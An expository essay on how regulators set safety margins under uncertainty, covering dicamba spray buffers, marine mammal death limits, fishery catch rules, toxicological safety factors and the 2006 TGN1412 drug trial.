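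In June 2020 a federal appeals court held in *National Family Farm Coalition v. USEPA* that the 2018 approvals violated the pesticide law. The judges found that EPA had "substantially understated" some risks and failed to acknowledge others. Their ruling cancelled three of the four products then approved.

EPA issued new approvals that October, and its *Memorandum Supporting Decision to Approve Registration for the Uses of Dicamba* (2020) compares the old and new rules. "Listed species" are those that federal law protects as endangered or threatened.

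| Rule | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Downwind buffer | 110 ft (34 m) | 240 ft (73 m) |
| Downwind buffer where listed species live | 110 ft | 310 ft (94 m) |
| Buffer on all sides where listed species live | 57 ft (17 m) | 57 ft |
| Additive that reduces vapour | Recommended | Required |
| End of spraying | Depends on crop growth and planting date | June 30 for soybeans, July 30 for cotton |

The wider buffers left a noticeable share of a field unsprayed. A square 40-acre field is 1,320 feet across. If the wind blows straight towards one edge, a 110-foot buffer leaves 8 percent of the field unsprayed and a 240-foot buffer leaves 18 percent. A buffer of 310 feet downwind and 57 feet on the other three sides leaves 34 percent unsprayed.

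### Turning field trials into a distance

To set a buffer, EPA had to choose which effect on plants to measure and then estimate how far from the sprayed field it would occur. Its 2016 assessment used soybean height and weight but not visible symptoms or yield loss. Jones, Norsworthy and Barber ran 26 field-scale drift trials in 2014 and 2015 and found that stunting and visible injury were associated with the largest yield losses when drift arrived as the soybeans began to flower. The same leaf cupping can therefore accompany a large or small yield loss, depending on when the drift arrives.

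For the 2020 rules, EPA reviewed field and laboratory studies from manufacturers, universities and published research. It chose endpoints that it considered cautious and estimated the distances at which exposure would fall below them. It treated soybeans as the most sensitive species, but Tindall and colleagues report a later study in which snap beans were 1.5 to 3.2 times as sensitive as soybeans, measured by the dose that deformed leaves.

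*Off-target movement assessment of dicamba in North America* (Soltani, 2020) reports trials in which dicamba injured soybeans as far as 250 metres away in Nebraska and Arkansas, more than three times the later 240-foot buffer. In Indiana, Michigan, Ontario and Wisconsin, the injury stopped within 20 metres. The trials took place before EPA required the additive, so vapour injury may have been worse than it would be with the additive, but they show that the distance a single national buffer has to cover varies widely by location.

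EPA concluded that a 240-foot buffer would keep harmful drift inside the field with 90 percent certainty, and a 310-foot buffer with 95 percent certainty. The protection from other widths can be roughly estimated by assuming that both figures refer to the same endpoint and that drift distances follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of large values. The median distance is then about 97 feet, and 99 percent certainty would require about 500 feet. On the same assumptions, the 110-foot buffer of 2018 would have contained the drift only 57 percent of the time.

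Farmers could use a narrower buffer if their sprayer had a hood that shielded the droplets from the wind. In a few trials with one model, drift reached only about 20 feet. Because the data were limited, EPA applied a safety factor of five, which gives 100 feet, and set the buffer at 110 feet. It allowed the narrower buffer only for that model or others that passed the same tests, and only on soybeans, because nobody had tested the hood over cotton. The safety factor accounted for uncertainty about drift but not for vapour, which rises after spraying.

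To control vapour, EPA relied mainly on the additive, which makes the spray less acidic and so less likely to evaporate. It estimated an 89 percent certainty that harmful vapour would stay within the field. In the 287 counties that also had the 57-foot buffer on all sides, the certainty rose above 95 percent. *Draft Ecological Risk Assessment for the Registration Review of Dicamba* (Lowit and Peck, 2022) gives the higher figure in its summary and the lower one in a footnote, although the lower figure applied wherever there was no buffer on all sides.

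A neighbour needs protection from both drift and vapour. If the two escape independently, the chance that neither does harm is 0.90 × 0.89, or about 80 percent. Even if they escape together as often as possible, the chance is only 89 percent. EPA's memorandum nevertheless gives 90 percent for the whole set of measures.

### The first season under the new rules

By mid-November 2021, EPA had received 3,461 reports of dicamba damage for that year, from 29 of the 34 states where farmers could spray it over their crops. The reports covered about 1.09 million acres (4,400 km²), mostly of ordinary soybeans. About 758,000 of those acres were in Arkansas, an area equal to a quarter of the state's soybean crop. The total does not include a 160,000-acre wildlife refuge in Arkansas where trees had symptoms.

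Tindall and colleagues count about 1,400 reports in 2017, 3,000 in 2018 and 3,300 in 2019, so the number did not fall when EPA more than doubled the downwind buffer. They have no count for 2020. EPA's 2020 memorandum gives somewhat lower figures for 2018 and 2019. The affected acreage may have fallen since 2017, but the 2017 figure of 3.6 million acres is a university scientist's estimate, and some states gave no acreage in 2021.

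The steady count is more worrying because the share of soybean acreage vulnerable to dicamba fell from 59 percent in 2018 to about a third in 2020. Tolerant varieties had spread, partly because some farmers planted them to protect themselves from their neighbours' spray.

Whether 3,461 reports contradict a 90 percent certainty depends on what the percentage refers to. It may refer to individual fields, meaning that each sprayed field has a 10 percent chance of harming plants beyond its edge. EPA (2025) estimates that from 2021 to 2023 farmers sprayed these products on 34 percent of cotton acres and 26 percent of soybean acres, or about 26 million acres at 2021 acreages. If the average field covers 100 acres, about 26,000 fields would cause such harm every year. That is more than seven times the number of reports, so the count alone doesn't disprove the 90 percent.

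But 26,000 harmful fields a year would be hard to reconcile with EPA's prediction that effects on neighbours would be minimal. The memorandum also states the figure as "a 90% confidence that there will be no offsite movement of dicamba." EPA's own staff attributed most of the 2021 season's incidents to dicamba, which contradicted that version.

Most of the reports describe visible symptoms such as cupped leaves, which can appear without any loss of yield, so some may record exposure below the endpoints that EPA used to set the buffer. But a grower of ornamental trees, who can't sell a deformed tree, would reasonably count the same symptoms as harm.

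### Vapour and many fields at once

The reported distances are the best evidence that vapour caused much of the damage. South Dakota's investigators documented damage one to two miles from the nearest dicamba application, and Arkansas officials reported some as far as 20 miles away. Arkansas required a one-mile buffer around research fields, 22 times as wide as EPA's 240-foot buffer, but academics still found damage at every research station in the eastern part of the state.

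Droplets from a tractor are unlikely to cause damage over such distances, and officials in Arkansas, Missouri, Nebraska and North Dakota thought vapour explained most cases. In Soltani's trials, plants that researchers had covered during spraying were still injured, which suggests that at five of the sites dicamba moved again after the droplets settled. The trials could not establish exactly in what form it moved.

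Heat makes dicamba evaporate faster, especially above 80 to 85°F (27 to 29°C). EPA had found that 82 percent of earlier incidents fell on days above 80°F, and it chose the June and July cut-off dates partly to avoid hot weather. But a cut-off date is a poor way to avoid heat across 34 states. Before the soybean cut-off, temperatures would stay below 80°F for 89 percent of the time in Minnesota but only 12 percent in Texas. The 82 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much spraying took place on hot days, because where nearly every day is hot, nearly every incident will fall on a hot day.

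Heat cannot explain the whole pattern either, since cool Minnesota sent in more reports than any other state. Severe drought in several states in 2021 may have made dicamba injury worse.

The number of fields may matter as much as the weather. A trial on one field can show that the vapour at its edge is too thin to injure a soybean, but the field still releases some vapour. As with the gas wells around sage-grouse leks, many fields that are each within the limit can together do harm. EPA reasoned in its memorandum that its measures would prevent a build-up in the air over a wide area because they would confine exposure to the treated field. That follows only if the vapour itself stays in the field, but a buffer based on an endpoint only has to keep each field's contribution below the harmful level.

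Audubon Arkansas, a conservation group, suspected such a build-up and trained volunteers to look for symptoms from 2019 to 2021. They documented damage in 20 counties, including in cemeteries, churchyards and state parks. Sites with symptoms in 2019 had them again in 2020. This is consistent with a build-up from many fields, but the volunteers did not measure how much dicamba came from each one. The pattern across states is also mixed, because Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi use a lot of dicamba but sent in few reports. In Mississippi, though, nearly 80 percent of soybeans may be tolerant, which would leave fewer plants to injure.

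### Broken rules and unreliable counts

EPA's certainty applied only to farmers who followed the label, and some did not. Officials in several states said farmers had sprayed after the cut-off date, by about four weeks in Arkansas. One university weed scientist said there were too few hours in the day to spray at the right stage and in permitted weather. South Dakota investigated 23 incidents and found violations in 15. The most common were missing records, in 11 cases, and missing training, in seven, neither of which causes dicamba to move into a neighbour's field. Four cases involved the wrong dose and one involved the additive. Investigators found no violation in the other eight incidents.

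Officials also doubted that farmers always left the required buffer, although none had direct knowledge of a violation. One academic thought damage would continue even if every farmer complied.

Older dicamba products, which evaporate more easily, are another possible source. A 2020 survey suggested that farmers had illegally used them after planting on about 5 percent of tolerant soybean acres. Farmers may also legally spray some of them on corn, where the restrictions are looser. The area of corn treated with dicamba grew by 30 percent between 2014 and 2020, and the average dose nearly doubled but remained less than half the dose on soybeans and cotton. Tindall and colleagues concluded that corn could contribute in some areas but was not the main reason for the incidents. Although Indiana restricted the older products and ended soybean spraying on June 20, it still had more than 130 reports.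 A state official doubted that farmers were using the older products on tolerant crops, which would leave the newer ones as the cause.

Manufacturers suggested that drought, weak soybean varieties or other herbicides had caused symptoms similar to dicamba injury. Some cases probably did have another cause, but EPA found no substantial evidence that many did. Most officials and academics who discussed drought thought it had made real dicamba injury worse.

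The reports may understate or overstate the damage. A comparison with a 2018 Department of Agriculture survey suggested that EPA heard of only about one incident in 25. In a survey of nearly 300 Midwestern growers of fruit, vegetables and other specialty crops, only 6 percent said they reported herbicide damage every time they found it. About half of those who gave reasons for not reporting were worried about relations with neighbours, and 40 percent saw no benefit in reporting. The damage may be overstated if a state and a manufacturer both reported the same incident, or if growers gave the size of a whole field when only part of it was damaged.

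Changes in reporting could hide a drop in damage. Minnesota and Iowa, which sent in the most reports in 2021, had introduced a way to notify the state of damage without asking for an investigation. If this encouraged more people to come forward, the same number of reports could represent fewer incidents. But growers elsewhere had stopped reporting damage because their reports led to nothing, which would hide an increase. The trend in reports is therefore weak evidence of whether damage rose or fell, although thousands of reports are strong evidence that it continued.

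### What EPA could not separate

Tindall and colleagues could not determine what share of the incidents came from vapour, drift, misuse or older products. Most reports gave EPA only a total for a state or company, without the dates needed to match damage to weather and spraying. Investigators often could not find the source, especially when the nearest known application was more than a mile away. A chemical tracer in the newer products could help identify drift, but it might not evaporate with the dicamba, so it could miss vapour, the route that most needed investigation.

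The causes need different remedies. A wider downwind buffer would reduce drift, but it would do little to protect an upwind neighbour from vapour the next day. Stricter enforcement would reduce late spraying, but it would not prevent damage from fields where the farmer complied. A limit on the total area that farmers spray at one time would reduce the build-up from many fields, but EPA had no such limit in 2020.

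The exact shares matter less for a decision about whether to allow the product. The legal test for a pesticide is its effects under "widespread and commonly recognized practice," so a rule that many farmers cannot follow is part of the risk. EPA's *Dicamba 2020 Registration Decision* acknowledges that after the 2021 season the agency was uncertain whether farmers could use dicamba over the crop without unreasonable risk to other plants. The page also reports more than 280 incidents in counties with the extra protections for listed species. EPA knew of no harm to a listed species, but it said the incidents suggested such harm was possible.

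### The 2026 rules

A court cancelled the 2020 approvals in 2024. On February 6, 2026, EPA (2026) approved spraying over tolerant crops again for the 2026 and 2027 seasons. The downwind buffer is still 240 feet, and farmers can reduce it if they use a hooded sprayer or have a windbreak. EPA's summary of the new rules doesn't list a buffer that surrounds the whole field. In areas with especially vulnerable species, farmers must instead do more to prevent runoff, for example by planting strips of vegetation.

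The annual limit fell from two pounds per acre to one, which EPA describes as the maximum application rate being "cut in half," but the limit for a single application is still half a pound. The 2020 rules allowed four applications a year, only two of them over the growing crop, and farmers may still make those two. A farmer who sprayed only over the crop can therefore use as much as before. Other farmers must use less over the year, but the change doesn't reduce the most dicamba that can leave a field after a single summer spraying, when neighbouring plants are most exposed.

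Other changes deal more directly with vapour. Farmers must add 40 ounces of the additive per acre, up from 20. They may not spray if the forecast for that day or the next reaches 95°F (35°C). EPA's summary of the new rules no longer lists the June and July cut-off dates. Temperature limits are more closely tied to the cause of the vapour than a single date for 34 states was, but they depend on accurate forecasts.

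When the forecast is between 85 and 95°F, a farmer may spray only half of their remaining dicamba-tolerant acres in a county and must wait at least two days to spray the rest. This is the closest the rules come to limiting how many fields are sprayed at once, but it applies to each farmer separately, so every farmer in a county could spray half their remaining acres on the same hot afternoon. Vapour can move for several days, so the second half may start releasing it before the first half has stopped. The limit doesn't apply below 85°F, even though EPA's earlier analysis found that evaporation may accelerate from 80°F.

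EPA says it will review incident reports, monitoring data and compliance after the 2027 season, and may then keep the rules, tighten them or end the approval. Farmers must keep records of every application. If investigators can match those records to the dates and places of damage, EPA may be able to distinguish damage caused by vapour from damage caused by misuse. It could not do this with the state totals it received in 2021.

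## Limits on marine mammal deaths and fish catches

EPA's dicamba rules limited what each farmer could spray but not what a whole county sprayed at once. US law instead sets one annual limit on deaths for each population of whales, seals and other marine mammals. Every death that people cause counts towards that limit, including deaths from fishing gear and ship strikes.

The law calls this limit *Potential Biological Removal* (PBR). Congress added it to the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1994. It is the product of three numbers:

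PBR = minimum population estimate × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

The second number comes from a simple model of population growth. A small population grows at its maximum rate, and its growth rate falls as it approaches the largest size its habitat can support (its *capacity*). At half of capacity, it grows at half the maximum rate, so removing that share of the animals each year would keep the population at that size. The other two numbers provide the safety margin.

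### A limit that rises with better surveys

Suppose a survey estimates 1,000 whales with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, which means that the standard error is half the estimate. The official guidelines in *U.S. Marine Mammal Stock Assessments* define the minimum population estimate as the 20th percentile of a lognormal distribution:

minimum = *N*/exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²))

Here the minimum is 1,000/1.49, or about 672 whales. The guidelines use a maximum growth rate of 4 percent for whales and dolphins unless there are reliable data for the population, and a recovery factor of 0.5 if its status is unknown. The limit is the minimum times half the growth rate times the recovery factor, or 672 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 6.7 deaths a year. Using 1,000 whales instead of the minimum and leaving out the recovery factor would give 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, so the safety margin is about 13 deaths a year.

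A more precise survey raises the limit even if it finds the same number of whales.

| Coefficient of variation | Minimum estimate | Limit (deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 553 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 672 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 846 | 8.5 |
| 0 (a perfect count) | 1,000 | 10.0 |

This gives a fishing fleet a reason to support better surveys. The guidelines also allow the recovery factor to rise from 0.5 to 0.75 if observers cover every trip of the only fishery that kills animals from a population. Once a survey is more than five years old, a recovery factor of 1.0 drops to 0.9, then falls by another 0.1 each year until it reaches 0.1, unless there is compelling evidence that the population has not declined.

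### Choosing the percentile by simulation

The 20th percentile came from computer simulations of surveying animals, setting a limit and killing some of them. *Managing Populations Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994* (Wade, 1994) describes a preliminary version of this work, and Wade published the work itself in 1998. Each simulated population had a carrying capacity of 10,000 animals and began at 30 or 60 percent of it. Whale populations could grow by at most 4 percent a year and seal populations by at most 12 percent.

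Every four simulated years, the program drew a survey result at random, with a coefficient of variation of 0.2 or 0.8, and calculated a new limit. Each year it removed a number of animals that varied randomly around that limit. Each run covered 100 years, and the program ran each case 1,000 times.

Wade set two targets. The first was that after 100 years, at least 95 percent of the populations would be above the size at which a population adds the most animals each year, about 60 percent of capacity in his model. The second was that populations starting at that size would have a 95 percent chance of being at least that large after 20 years.

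Limits based on the best population estimate met the 100-year target only when surveys were precise. When surveys were imprecise, limits had to be based on the 40th percentile of the estimate or lower for whales, and the 20th for seals. Wade chose the 20th percentile because it worked in every case.

A limit based on an unbiased estimate can fail because a large overestimate does damage before the next survey corrects it. At a coefficient of variation of 0.8, about one survey in 20 gives a figure at least 2.5 times the true number. For seals, a limit based on the best estimate would then allow people to kill about 15 percent of the population every year for four years, which is more than the population can replace. Using the 20th percentile would reduce that to about 8 percent. Whales probably tolerate a higher percentile because their limit is a smaller share of the population, so one overestimate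 does less damage.

The simulations also show why a 20th percentile can give 95 percent protection. Some surveys will still put the minimum above the true number of animals, but later surveys replace those estimates, and the limit falls if the population does. Wade's targets are for the state of the population after many such errors and corrections, while the percentile only sets the chance of error in a single estimate.

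### What the recovery factor covers

A percentile allows for random error in a survey, but not for a survey that always counts too many animals. Wade therefore ran further trials with hidden faults. In separate trials, the true number of deaths was twice the estimate, the survey reported twice as many animals as there were, or the population could grow only half as fast as assumed. In others, the random error in the surveys or the variation in deaths was larger than stated, or the time between surveys was doubled.

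Recovery factors of 0.5 for seals and 0.65 for whales kept 95 percent of the populations on target, or close to it. The two federal agencies behind the guidelines adopted 0.5 for both after further simulations, which assumed that populations add the most animals at 50 percent of capacity. For endangered species, the agencies wanted human-caused deaths to delay recovery by no more than 10 percent. That required a factor of 0.15, but they chose 0.1, the lowest the law allows, in case of errors they had not simulated.

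Wade acknowledged that a lower percentile could also have covered the hidden faults. He preferred two separate precautions because each could be relaxed in response to a different improvement in the data.

Later simulations gave less reassuring results for biased surveys. *Robustness of potential biological removal to monitoring, environmental, and management uncertainties* (Punt, Siple and colleagues, 2020) used a more detailed model that tracked the animals' age and sex. With accurate surveys and a recovery factor of 0.5, most simulated populations met the 100-year target with at least 95 percent probability. When survey estimates were twice the true number of animals, the chance of recovery was much lower.

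An abundance estimate that is twice the true number exactly cancels a recovery factor of 0.5, leaving only the precaution that comes from using a low percentile of the estimate. Greater precision then makes the problem worse. If a survey reports 2,000 whales when there are 1,000, reducing its coefficient of variation from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the limit from 11 deaths a year to 17. A rule that allows higher limits for more precise data therefore needs a check for bias as well as random error, because repeating a biased survey makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

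Punt and colleagues also simulated catastrophes, such as disease, that had a 10 percent chance of striking each year and killed half the animals. Almost no population recovered, and limits on fishing could not have changed that. In other simulations, two fisheries killed animals from the same population, but only one had to obey a limit. Recovery was usually less likely, though controlling one fishery generally helped.

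A limit can also fail if separate populations are mistaken for one. Taylor (1997) found that a hunted or netted group declines below its target if animals arriving from neighbouring groups add less than a few percent to its numbers each year. Suppose the 1,000 whales in the example are actually several isolated groups, and all 6.7 deaths fall on a group of 150. That group loses 4.5 percent of its members a year, more than its maximum growth rate of 4 percent, so it will eventually disappear even though the deaths stay within the limit. Taylor noted that the method for choosing a recovery factor did not account for uncertainty about whether animals belong to one population or several.

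### Right whales and a limit that people exceed

The North Atlantic right whale has an unusually precise population estimate. *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024* estimates that there were 384 whales at the start of 2024, with a 95 percent interval of 375 to 394, so using the 20th percentile instead of the best estimate lowers the limit on deaths by only about 1 percent. With 4 percent growth and the recovery factor of 0.1 for endangered species, the limit is about 0.76 deaths a year, or three every four years.

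Coastal Review (2025) reports that researchers documented five deaths in 2024, along with 16 entanglements and eight vessel collisions. Even if people caused only one of the five deaths, that year's total was over the limit. The population has grown slowly since 2020, after falling sharply over the previous five years, but the 384-whale estimate came with a warning that annual deaths were still too high for recovery.

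When deaths exceed the limit, officials must act, usually through a plan to reduce deaths, but fishing does not automatically stop. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the plan that covers right whales dates from 1997, so it was in force during the decline. Congress has since barred federal officials from adding protections for the species until 2029, the Pulitzer Center reports.

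Part of the problem also lies outside US control. NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale (Eubalaena glacialis)* (2024) describes the whales' range as extending from the southeastern United States to Canada. The Government of Canada's *Report on the Progress of Recovery Strategy Implementation* (2025) records unprecedented numbers of deaths in the Gulf of St. Lawrence in 2017 and 2019. Wade assumed in the simulations that actual deaths would average out at the limit, but right whale deaths have not, and neither a better survey nor a lower percentile would fix that.

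### An accepted probability of overfishing

Fisheries managers use a similar calculation with a much smaller margin. Scientists estimate the *overfishing limit*, the year's catch that results from fishing at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable catch over the long term. The true limit is unknown, so managers choose the probability they will accept, called *P\**, that the allowed catch exceeds it.

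The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends catch limits off the US west coast, assumes that the errors follow a lognormal distribution. The allowed catch is then

overfishing limit × exp(*z* × *σ*)

where *σ* is the typical size of the error on a logarithmic scale and *z* is the point on a standard normal distribution with probability *P\** below it. For *P\** = 45 percent, *z* is −0.126. With *σ* = 0.36, the multiplier is exp(−0.045) = 0.956, so the catch falls by about 4 percent. For *P\** = 25 percent, *z* is −0.674 and the catch falls by about 22 percent.

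The table shows the cut for different values of *σ*. The council first used 0.36 for the species with the best data. It now uses 0.5 for those species, 1.0 for species with moderate data, and 2.0 for those with poor data.

| Accepted probability | *σ* = 0.36 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1.0 | *σ* = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4% | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| 40% | 9% | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| 25% | 22% | 29% | 49% | 74% |
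| 5% | 45% | 56% | 81% | 96% |

The council usually chooses 40 or 45 percent, which is close to even odds. By comparison, the International Whaling Commission's procedure sets catches near the 40th percentile of its calculated limits, and PBR uses the 20th percentile before applying the recovery factor.

One reason to accept such a high probability is that a single year of overfishing rarely ruins a stock, whereas a 5 percent limit would cut catches by about half even where the data are good. But the errors do not average out over the years, because an assessment that overestimates a stock makes the catch limit too high every year until scientists replace it. Chronic overfishing does deplete stocks. Overfishing may still be less common than *P\** implies, because catches of some species stay well below what the rule allows. Unlike Wade's targets, *P\** does not directly indicate what will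 happen to the fish.

### How the error value was estimated and revised

Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, estimated *σ* from 81 assessments of 17 west coast stocks. They measured how much the assessments of each stock differed in their estimates of its size in the same year. For example, 15 assessments of Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied species, gave estimates from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes for the weight of spawning fish in 1985. Across all the stocks, the typical difference from the average estimate gave the value of 0.36.

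The assessments' margins of error were much too small. On average they implied a coefficient of variation of 18 percent, while the differences between assessments implied 37 percent. Assessments disagreed most about the shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water fish, yet its latest assessment tied for the smallest stated error, at 9 percent. Its estimates had changed sharply when scientists revised their assumptions about which sizes of fish the nets caught.

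Ralston and colleagues explain that the stated error is often smaller for assessments with little data, because scientists fill the gaps with fixed assumptions that the calculation treats as certain. A rule that used each assessment's stated error would therefore allow catches to take a larger share of the estimated limit where people knew less. The council avoids this by assigning *σ* according to the quality of the data. However, it assumed, rather than measured, that the values for the two poorer categories were two and four times the value for the best.

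Ralston and colleagues regarded 0.36 as a lower bound because it covered errors in estimating the current stock but not errors in forecasting the stock or choosing the fishing rate. Repeat assessments also reuse much of the same data, so their results can be similar even when they are all wrong.

In *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019), Privitera-Johnson and Punt added newer assessments, which raised the figure only to 0.389. When they compared forecasts of the overfishing limit itself, they got 0.533, or 0.485 after allowing for random variation in the number of young fish. The council's scientific committee preferred a method based on one-year forecasts, which gave 0.439 for a subset of the species. The committee scaled that value up to represent all the species and recommended 0.50, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical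 Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019).

At *P\** = 45 percent, the revision made little difference to the risk. If *σ* was really 0.5, the old 4 percent cut had carried a 46 percent chance of exceeding the true limit. An error in *σ* matters most to managers who want the most protection. If a manager had wanted a 5 percent chance, the true chance would have been about 12 percent.

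The committee also made *σ* grow by 7.5 percent of its starting value for each year after an assessment, except for species with the poorest data. At *P\** = 45 percent, the cut for a well-studied species rises from 6.1 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the tenth. A new assessment resets *σ* and shrinks the cut, so fishers face a larger cut when an assessment is late. In October 2025, for example, a government shutdown suspended federal fish surveys and stock assessments.

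### Extra scrutiny for bad news

The *P\** rule assumes that assessments overestimate the limit as often as they underestimate it. Satterthwaite (2023), in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, argues that the review process can make this assumption false, because an assessment that would force a cut in fishing tends to get more scrutiny than one that would allow more fishing. After complaints about repeated reviews of pessimistic assessments in 2021, a voting member of the Pacific council defended the extra scrutiny as logical, since managers and fishers need confidence in such results.

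A simple version of Satterthwaite's argument shows how careful checking can create bias. Suppose reviewers send back the 10 percent of assessments that most underestimate the overfishing limit, and new teams repeat them with new, unbiased errors. Each repeat is likely to be more accurate. But nobody repeats the assessments that were too high, so with *σ* = 0.5 the median estimate is now about 6 percent above the true limit. An intended 45 percent chance of exceeding that limit becomes 49.5 percent, which removes nearly all the protection. Estimates of the shared service's limit would be biased in the same way if engineers repeated only the load tests that gave disappointingly low limits.

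Satterthwaite simulated two million stocks under several patterns of review and found that plausible amounts of one-sided scrutiny could create a bias about as large as the difference between the cuts for commonly used values of *P\**. He thought this unlikely to undermine scientific advice as a whole, and noted that surprisingly good results sometimes face extra checks too. But a council that lowered *P\** from 45 to 40 percent to be more careful could lose the whole benefit to one-sided scrutiny.

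## Tenfold safety factors and the 2006 TGN1412 drug trial

Unlike fisheries scientists, who estimate a catch limit from data on the fish it protects, toxicologists usually test on animals, because it would be unethical to poison people to find out how much of a chemical harms them. They look for the highest dose that causes no observed harm in the animals, the *no-effect level*. They then divide that dose by *uncertainty factors*, normally ten for differences between species and ten for differences between people. If the no-effect level in rats is 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 20/(10 × 10) = 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day.

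Toxicologists divide again when data are missing. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the European Food Safety Authority's current practice, recommends another factor of 2 if the animals received the chemical for about 90 days instead of most of their lives. If even the lowest dose caused harm, and nobody can fit a dose-response curve to the results, toxicologists divide by the ratio between neighbouring doses in the study, which is 3 for doses of 10, 30 and 90. The guidance gives no standard number for other gaps, such as a missing study of effects on reproduction, and experts have to justify one case by case.

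### How much protection a factor of 100 gives

Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Lehman and Fitzhugh, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954, and an international committee on food additives adopted it a few years later. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* describes the number as arbitrary. Its early supporters expected it to cover differences between species, the greater sensitivity of some people, and the combined effect of several chemicals in food. Toxicologists later interpreted it as a factor of ten for differences between species multiplied by a factor of ten for differences among people, which leaves nothing for the combined effects.

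Measurements can now replace parts of the safety factor. Bennekou and colleagues split the tenfold factor for species differences into a factor of 4 for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and a factor of 2.5 for how strongly the tissues respond. If data show that rats and people remove a chemical equally well, the factor of 4 drops to 1 and the total falls from 100 to 25. Better data therefore raise the limit, as a more precise survey does for whales.

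The evidence for the smaller factors is mixed. In one analysis of pesticide ingredients that Bennekou and colleagues cite, the no-effect level in 90-day rat studies was typically 2.5 times the level in long-term studies, and in a quarter of cases more than 5 times. On those figures, a factor of 2 is often too small. But rats eat less per kilogram of body weight as they grow, so the same feed gives older rats a lower dose. This accounts for a factor of about 1.7, which leaves a typical ratio of only 1.5.

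The no-effect level is uncertain because it depends on how many animals the researchers used. If none of ten animals shows harm, the true chance of harm at that dose could still be as high as 26 percent, since all ten would then escape harm about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Many toxicologists therefore prefer to fit a curve to the results from all the doses and start from a *benchmark dose*, the dose at which the curve reaches a chosen small effect. They use the lower confidence limit of that dose, so a small or noisy study gives a lower starting point.

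### Multiplying worst cases

The product of several worst-case factors can be far too cautious. If each of three independent factors has a 5 percent chance of being too small, the chance that all three are too small for the same chemical is 1 in 8,000.

Probabilistic methods give each factor a range and combine the ranges. Chiu and Slob (2015) developed a general version in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*. It estimates the dose at which a chosen share of people would have an effect of a chosen size, with a confidence interval. A regulator can then say, for example, with 95 percent confidence that a given dose would affect no more than 1 percent of people.

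*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* applies this to HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical also known as GenX. The lower limit of the benchmark dose in animals was 0.20 milligrams per kilogram a day, for an effect on the testes. The analysis used these ranges for the factors:

| Source of uncertainty | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in body size between animals and people | 8.0 | 15.2 |
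| Other differences between species | 0.33 | 3 |
| Difference between typical people and the most sensitive 1 percent | 2.2 | 41.9 |

Multiplying the three high values gives a factor of about 1,900 and a limit of 0.0001. The probabilistic calculation gives 0.0005, nearly five times as high, because a chemical is unlikely to be at the bad end of every range at once.

The ranges also show how cautious the other limits are. The following chances are approximate and are calculated assuming that the uncertainties are independent and lognormally distributed.

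| Method | Limit (mg/kg a day) | Chance that more than 1% of people are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing 0.20 by 100 | 0.002 | 36% |
| The study's conventional limit | 0.001 | 17% |
| Probabilistic lower limit | 0.0005 | 5% |
| Multiplying every worst case | 0.0001 | 0.2% |

The usual tenfold safety factors are therefore not worst-case values here. The median estimate of the factor needed for differences between people is 9.7, so a factor of 10 has only about an even chance of covering all but the most sensitive 1 percent.

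Regulators have been slow to change, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has not yet adopted a standard probabilistic method. Bennekou and colleagues kept the factor of 100 because changing it would need international agreement, but they asked for an international review of the factor's basis and a study of probabilistic methods.

A probabilistic limit also depends on accurate ranges. Toxicologists estimate these ranges from data on other chemicals, and *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that uncertainty about how much chemicals differ calls for a larger factor. But no range drawn from ordinary chemicals will cover a new chemical that harms people through a mechanism the test animals lack.

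### The first human dose of TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero was developing to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. It attached to CD28, a receptor on white blood cells called T cells. T cells normally need another signal to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them by itself.

The main danger was a *cytokine storm*, in which immune cells release large amounts of the proteins that drive inflammation. *The calm after the cytokine storm* (St. Clair, 2008) describes the tests in which cynomolgus monkeys received four weekly doses of 5 or 50 milligrams per kilogram. The higher dose moderately raised three of these proteins but didn't significantly change two of the most important, TNF-alpha and interferon-gamma. TeGenero took 50 milligrams per kilogram as the no-effect level and judged the risk of a cytokine storm in people fairly low.

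Sims's *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* explains how the monkeys' no-effect level of 50 milligrams per kilogram became a starting dose for people. Converting it by body surface area gave 16 milligrams per kilogram. The standard minimum safety factor of ten reduced this to 1.6, and a further reduction brought it to 0.1, 500 times lower than the no-effect level. The conversion for body size accounted for about a factor of three, so the safety margin was a factor of 160, with no adjustment for the possibility that the drug was more potent in people.

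### Six reactions in one morning

On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first trial of TGN1412, in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the men, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that the infusions were ten minutes apart and lasted three to six minutes each.

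All six men who received the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Their median level of TNF-alpha rose from 2.8 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre in the first hour. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one of them lost tissue on his fingers and toes.

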